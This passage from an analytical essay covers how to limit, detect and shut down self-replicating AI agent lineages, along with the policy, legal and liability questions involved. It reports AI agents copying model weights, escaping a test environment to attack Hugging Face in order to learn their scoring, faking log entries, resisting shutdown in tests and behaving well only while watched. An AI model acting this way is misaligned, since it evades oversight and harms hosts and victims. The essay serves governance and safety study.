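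A founder could enforce a lineage cap by making all the copies draw on one account. The account has to reserve the money for each payment before approving it. Otherwise, 1,024 copies might all see the same unspent $100 and spend a dollar each, for a total of about ten times the cap. Copies that spend first also get more from a shared account, so over time it could favour greedy copies.

If an agent has to split its budget with each copy it makes, the total budget never rises. An agent with $100 a day gives its copy $50 and keeps $50, and the copy divides its share in the same way if it copies itself. Every new copy therefore costs its parent money. But a useful copy may run short while an idle one has money to spare, and someone outside the lineage still has to make sure that agents can't increase their own allowances.

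A lineage budget stops limiting growth once copies can keep their own earnings and spend them freely, just as a fixed supply of parts stops limiting replicating machines that can get parts elsewhere. To prevent this, hosts and model providers would have to charge every purchase to the lineage's budget, so they would need to know which lineage each customer belongs to. A register could supply that information for copies that have child entries in it.

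This kind of limit needs no new institutions when helper agents all run on their operator's account, because a spending cap on that account already covers every helper. Limits are harder to set when a copy can open its own account, which the operator's cap doesn't cover.

### What the law required in late 2026

Existing law did little to limit copying in advance. Blycha and colleagues describe the European Union's AI Act as a first step, though they favour registration and so have some reason to stress the gaps. Providers of certain high-risk AI systems must register themselves and their systems in an EU database before putting the systems on the market. The database records that a system exists and who provides it, but doesn't control what the system does afterwards. It also leaves out AI agents outside the listed high-risk categories, probably most of them.

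In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including by "employing AI agents" to take data, but prosecution comes after the break-in. The order's section on new AI models states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing for their development or release. Blycha and colleagues argue that their register would be compatible with this because it would cover agents in use and the people responsible for them, not the release of models.

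A draft law that went to Vietnam's National Assembly in October 2026 would come closer to registration by extending electronic identity to software and making each program traceable to its owner or manager. According to Blycha and colleagues, no digital identity system in force yet covered AI agents.

### Whether Anthropic dropped its replication threshold

An AI company can also set a limit for itself by promising stronger safeguards once its models can copy themselves. Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. Live in the Future later reported that version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, had "dropped entirely" the threshold for self-replication. Live in the Future stressed the timing because Palisade reported Claude's 81 percent success rate at copying three months after that date.

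The important change seems to have come much earlier. Under the original policy, a model that showed certain early signs of being able to copy itself would have reached "ASL-3", a level at which Anthropic had to strengthen its safeguards. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling* describes the test that Anthropic used for Claude 3. A model met the threshold if it passed at least half of a set of tasks, and one success in ten attempts counted as a pass.

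That threshold was cautious because a model could cross it and still almost never complete every step in a row. *RepliBench* used similarly generous scoring, and the best model it tested might well have crossed Anthropic's original threshold, although the tasks were different.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024 and mentioned autonomous replication only in brackets, as an example of capabilities that "may warrant similar attention" to automated AI research. The nearest test to one for replication was a "checkpoint" for software tasks that would take two to eight hours. Anthropic aimed to have met, or nearly met, the ASL-3 security standard by the time a model reached this checkpoint. A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that the company had downgraded replication from a threshold to a checkpoint without explaining why.

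In its changelog, Anthropic calls version 3.0 "a comprehensive rewrite" but does not mention removing a replication threshold. Replication had stopped being a trigger in its own right sixteen months earlier, so if version 3.0 deleted anything on the subject, it was probably the remark in brackets. The report is right that Anthropic gave up the threshold, but it appears to have the date wrong.

There is no sign that Anthropic has since brought it back. In December, Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July 2026, as its current policy. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the thresholds the company had recently changed concerned automated AI research and biological and chemical weapons.

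Even the original threshold would have covered only Anthropic's own models. In Palisade's experiment, Claude copied Qwen's weights, and stronger security around Claude's own weights would not have prevented that.

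## Finding and stopping copies, and deciding who is liable

If limits set in advance fail, a lineage of AI agents shrinks only when people shut copies down faster than the remaining ones multiply. Suppose the number of copies doubles every T days, and each day companies and authorities shut down a fraction h of them, the takedown rate. Then

N(tomorrow) = N(today) × 2^(1/T) × (1 − h)

and the lineage shrinks only if

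h > 1 − 2^(−1/T)

If copies double every three days, the threshold is 20.6 percent, so more than a fifth of all copies must be removed every day. The invented agent needed twenty days to pay for a copy, and at that rate the threshold is 3.4 percent. Anything that makes copying more expensive therefore makes takedown easier too.

The table starts with 1,024 copies that double every three days.

| Shut down each day | Result | Total shutdowns needed |
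|---|---|---|
| 20% | still growing, doubling every 88 days | no limit |
| 25% | about one copy left after four months | about 5,900 |
| 50% | about one copy left after fifteen days | about 1,700 |

The takedown rate is a share of all copies, including those nobody has found. If investigators know of only half the copies, they must shut down more than 41 percent of the known ones every day. If they know of less than a fifth, even shutting down every known copy will not stop the spread.

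Late discovery is worse than slow removal. At this doubling time, a lineage grows about a thousandfold for every 30 days it goes unnoticed. By contrast, a trading company's dishonest factor gained only twice as much when discovery took twice as long.

### Where people can stop a copy

Air and colleagues warn that once an agent spreads beyond the computers it started on, there is "no single off switch". Perez (2026) argues similarly in *The Law of Stop* that, for AI agents in general, the developer, the deployer (whoever puts the agent to work) and the company running the computers can each stop only part of the system.

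A hosting company can switch off a copy whatever model it uses, but first has to know which customer is the copy. A victim can block an attack without identifying the attacker. Hugging Face stopped the July 2026 intrusion before anyone knew who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. In those four days, a lineage that doubled every three days would have grown to about two and a half times its size.

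A model provider can cut off every copy that rents its model, but if it cannot tell a lineage's copies from its other customers, it may have to cut off those customers too. Anthropic faced a similar problem in June 2026, when the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. It could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not fully restore access until 1 July. A provider also has no power over copies that run an open-weight model.

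Payment services can cut off a seller's income, at least until the seller finds another way to get paid. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied "booters", websites that flood a victim's internet connection with traffic for a few dollars a month. PayPal closed accounts linked to booters in 2017. The booters' revenue fell significantly, and they switched to cryptocurrency.

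Revenue also depends on customers, who are sometimes easier to reach than the sellers. Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning people that booters, services that carry out denial-of-service attacks for a fee, were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks elsewhere kept rising, but the effect vanished soon after the advertisements ended. A similar campaign could slow the copying of a lineage of AI agents that must cover its costs, even if no one can find the copies.

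Suppliers of the software that agents run on, such as OpenClaw or Automaton, could send an update that shuts down unlawful copies. The update would work only on copies that install it, and anyone can keep an old version of an open-source program.

An agent might also resist being shut down. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) notes that agents have tried to avoid shutdown in tests, but reports no confirmed case outside research settings. The agents in the July incident broke out of their test environment, and METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their work was scored. Perez cites the incident as a sign that agents now resist shutdown outside the laboratory, but trying to learn how work is scored is different from trying to stay switched on.

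### How Emotet came back

Emotet was malicious software that spread through emails sent from infected computers. The group behind it sold access to those computers. Emotet is only a partial parallel to a lineage of AI agents, because people controlled the infected computers through central servers.

That central control made a takedown possible. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took over a network of several hundred servers "from the inside", according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). The Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* explains that police replaced the malware on those servers with their own file. Infected computers would download the file as a routine update, and it would then block the operators from contacting them. About 1.6 million computers appeared to have been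 infected in the previous nine and a half months. ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET* quotes one participant, who said that the team had also taken the group's backups and that "It's going to be very hard for them to recover".

Emotet returned ten months later with help from TrickBot, another criminal network. Black Lotus Labs' *Emotet Redux* (2022) found that it had new encryption and, by March 2022, had infected about 130,000 computers in 179 countries. In less than four months, it had reached about 8 percent of its earlier total.

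The police had cut off the infected computers but had not caught everyone who could rebuild the network, and those people had a financial reason to do so. According to ITPro's *Europol takes down 'dangerous' Emotet botnet*, investigators found that $10.5 million had moved through one cryptocurrency platform in two years, while the group had spent about $500,000 maintaining its infrastructure. An AI lineage would be even easier to restart, because it would take only a saved set of agent files and access to a model.

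Emotet's comeback eventually failed. A June 2024 report carried by Vulners found no new activity since early April 2023. The reason is unclear, as police were still trying to identify Emotet's developer, according to Dark Reading's *Europol's Hunt Begins for Emotet Malware Mastermind*.

Police have since turned to repeated raids. *Operation Endgame Takes Down Droppers* (Riehle, 2024) lists Bumblebee, a program that installs other malware, among those shut down in May 2024. *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware* (Riehle, 2025) lists Bumblebee again a year later. Another round of raids took down 1,025 servers, according to Eurojust.

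### Whether partial removal breeds hardier copies

An antibiotic that kills most bacteria can leave the resistant ones to multiply. By analogy, some people argue that authorities should not attack a lineage unless they can expect to remove all of it, because the surviving copies will be the hardest to remove.

Suppose ten of 1,000 copies are hard to find and the rest are ordinary. Both groups double every three days. Authorities shut down 40 percent of the ordinary copies each day but only 10 percent of the hard-to-find ones.

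| Day | Ordinary copies | Hard-to-find copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 13 | 26 | 51 | 77 |
| 37 | 0 | 1,046 | 1,046 |

After two weeks, the takedown has reduced the number of copies by 92 percent. By day 37 the lineage is back to its original size and consists entirely of copies that the authorities are bad at finding. Without the takedown, there would have been about 5.2 million copies by then, including some 52,000 of the hard-to-find type. The takedown therefore left fewer copies of both types, but made a larger share of them hard to find.

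The antibiotic argument is stronger when copies compete. In the earlier example of a full market, 30,000 copies each earned just enough to keep running, so none could afford to multiply. If authorities shut down 10,000 of them, each survivor would have $10 a day to spend on copying, so the takedown would cause the hard-to-find copies to multiply.

In December 2022, police seized 48 of the largest booters, which are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. Of these, 25 returned, typically within a day. In May 2023 police seized 11, including nine that had already come back once, and all 11 returned. If each had had the same 52 percent chance of returning as in the first round, all 11 would return only about once in 1,300 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The median time operators needed to get a newly registered web address working also fell, from eight hours to two. The share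 of seized addresses registered in the United States, where police could most easily seize them, fell from 88 to 69 percent.

This fits the argument, but the operators may have learned from the first raid. Some had prepared even before a first raid. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) describes a booter that returned three days after a 2018 seizure, using an address registered six months earlier. Vu and colleagues also warn that the samples are too small to compare return times reliably.

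The services that returned had 80 to 90 percent fewer visits. The first round cut attacks worldwide by 20 to 40 percent, but the second had little effect, and the overall reduction lasted six weeks at most. Partial removal therefore delayed the problem and left hardier survivors. This is a reason to follow up quickly with different methods, and it only weakly supports leaving a growing lineage alone.

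### Managing AI agents like employees

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents will work on AI agents. Financial incentives work on people because people want money, but an AI agent pursues whatever goals its design and training give it. A developer could make the agent want money for itself, but that would create the conflict of interest that incentives are supposed to solve. Many failures also come from incompetence, which incentives don't fix.

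Monitoring is difficult because agents work quickly, in large numbers, and on tasks whose results are hard to judge. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they may have the same faults. Enforcement is harder still, since fines, prison and a bad reputation may not deter an agent. If a developer made an agent value its freedom so that punishment would deter it, the agent would also have a reason to resist being shut down.

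A fine may not deter an AI agent, as Kolt argues, but if someone can collect it, it takes away money the agent could have spent on copies. A fine can therefore slow the growth of a lineage even if it doesn't deter the agents in it.

A common-law rule on delegation would suit copying. An agent may normally appoint a subagent only if it reasonably believes that its principal consents, or in an emergency when it cannot reach the principal. Under this rule, an AI agent could not normally copy itself if its instructions didn't mention copying. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents with such instructions acted as if copying were allowed.

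Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, are more optimistic about economic methods. They consider a supervising AI agent that divides a job among other agents. It cannot see everything they have read, all of their reasoning, or how their weights produce a decision. If their goals differ from the supervisor's, they can exploit what it cannot see in the two ways Arrow described. An agent can secretly do the wrong thing now (hidden action), or behave well until it has gained trust (hidden information).

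Their proposed remedy is to restrict what agents can do and change what agents gain from it. Their example is a worker who tries harder for a bonus than for a fixed wage.

Rauba and colleagues disagree with Kolt about whether AI agents respond to rewards. They argue that developers train agents to maximise an objective, so the economist's model may fit agents better than it fits people. Kolt would presumably reply that the objective is rarely money. Both can be right if the reward has to come during training, which would give developers a means of control that courts and customers lack. Rauba and colleagues have not tested any such scheme, and they do not say what a contract with an AI agent would be.

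The July incident fits Kolt's account better in one respect. Many agents correctly carried out assignments that were based on another agent's mistake, so better incentives for them would not have helped.

### Inspecting and rerunning a copy

Overseers of AI agents also have advantages that a trading company's committee never had. The Hudson's Bay Company waited a year for its account books, while an AI agent can record every action as it happens. Developers can often read the agent's written reasoning. Kolt points out that researchers can also run experiments on AI agents that they could not run on people. In one study, researchers built deceptive agents to test whether safety methods would work on them.

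An overseer can also put the same copy in the same situation repeatedly. If it misbehaves in one run out of a hundred on average, 300 runs give a 95 percent chance of seeing the misbehavior at least once. The Hudson's Bay Company could not rerun George Geyer's years at Port Nelson. By testing one copy, the overseer also learns about every other copy with the same weights and files, whereas the company could not judge the factor at one post by the honesty of the factor at another.

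In the condition for honesty, these methods raise the chance of detection and shorten the delay. But they don't give the agent anything to lose. They also work only on copies the overseer can obtain, and a copy whose memory has changed needs its own tests.

The records can be too long for anyone to read, and an agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. Agents can also fake entries, as some did in July. An agent that recognises a test may behave well only until the test is over.

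### Who should pay for the damage

If a copy of an AI agent causes harm, the victim might sue the developer of the model, the deployer who launched the first copy, or the host that rented it a computer.

| Who is liable | What they can do to prevent harm | Main weakness of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | test the model and change it | cannot recall an open-weight model, and may never see the agent files |
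| Deployer | set the agent's purpose, budget and permission to copy | may be poor or anonymous |
| Host | check who is paying, and switch the copy off | usually does not know what a customer's program is doing |

Under ordinary agency law, a principal is less likely to be liable the more independently the agent acts. Kolt warns that a deployer could therefore escape liability by not controlling its agents, much as a franchisor in Australia has a better defence if it has little control over its outlets. He would instead consider who could have prevented the harm and who can afford to pay for it.

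Kolt also suggests adapting a rule that makes principals liable for carelessness in choosing, training or supervising an agent. This would cover both developers and deployers. The rule applies only to foreseeable harm, and Kolt thinks that limit may not suit AI agents because they are so unpredictable. A deployer who let an agent copy itself could hardly argue that the copies were unforeseeable, but might argue that the actions of the fortieth generation were.

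A host that is liable only after a credible warning has a reason to act where action does the most good. Suppose one customer in 10,000 is an unlawful copy that will do $5,000 of damage, and a thorough check costs $1 per customer. The expected damage is 50 cents per customer, so a host liable for all of it would spend less paying for the damage than checking. If a warning then names a customer who has an even chance of being such a copy, the expected damage from that customer is $2,500, and switching it off is clearly worthwhile. The warning must be quick, because a lineage that doubles every three days grows fivefold in a week.

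### When the operator has vanished

A deployer may be bankrupt, untraceable or dead while the copies keep running. A court could seize a copy's earnings, but only if an exchange holds the money or somebody has the wallet's key. If the earnings can't be seized, the victim bears the loss unless the law makes the developer or host pay, or the deployer has set money aside.

Insurance would help if the deployer had to buy it before launching an agent, because the insurer could charge more for risky agents and insist on tests. But cover lapses when nobody pays the premium, and copies tend to fail together. If each of 1,000 copies has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $20,000 of damage, the insurer can expect to pay an average of $200,000 a year. If the accidents are independent, an insurer with $300,000 in reserve would survive most years. If they all depend on one shared flaw, the average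 is the same, but there is a 1 percent chance each year of a $20 million bill, which would bankrupt that insurer.

A deposit remains available after the deployer disappears, and it also slows growth. The invented agent needed $600 to launch a copy and saved $30 a day. With a $300 deposit on each copy, the doubling time would rise from 20 to 30 days, and the lineage would have 4,096 copies after 360 days instead of 262,144. A deployer that could get the deposit back by shutting the copy down would have a reason not to abandon it, but proving that no duplicate is running elsewhere would be difficult. A $300 deposit would also cover little of a $20,000 accident unless many copies' deposits were pooled. Neither insurance nor deposits would cover agents whose deployers never registered them.

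### The law in late 2026

Few laws gave anyone clear power to stop a running agent. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven, some of which were not yet in force. No American law specific to AI let the government halt a running system. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, was still a bill when he wrote in October.

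The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or similar control, and requires deployers to suspend a system they have reason to think is dangerous. Public authorities cannot press the button themselves. The European Commission can order a provider to withdraw a general-purpose model from the market, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Such an order would not erase weights people had already downloaded.

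Korea lets the head of any central government agency demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Perez doubts that a power spread across agencies would work in a real emergency. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility most clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can order a suspension or recall.

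New legal powers alone may not be enough to stop AI agents. Perez used two AI models to classify 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI, and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80 percent of them. In 506 of the 632 cases where a stop was possible but didn't happen, the main thing missing was legal authority, but for AI agents and physical systems it was usually the technical means. The overall figure depends heavily on how Perez classified deepfakes and similar content, though the result for agents depends on it less.

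The EU had gone furthest on compensation. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. It compensates only individuals, so a business in Hugging Face's position could not use it. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which could include some of the programs and models an independent copy would run on.
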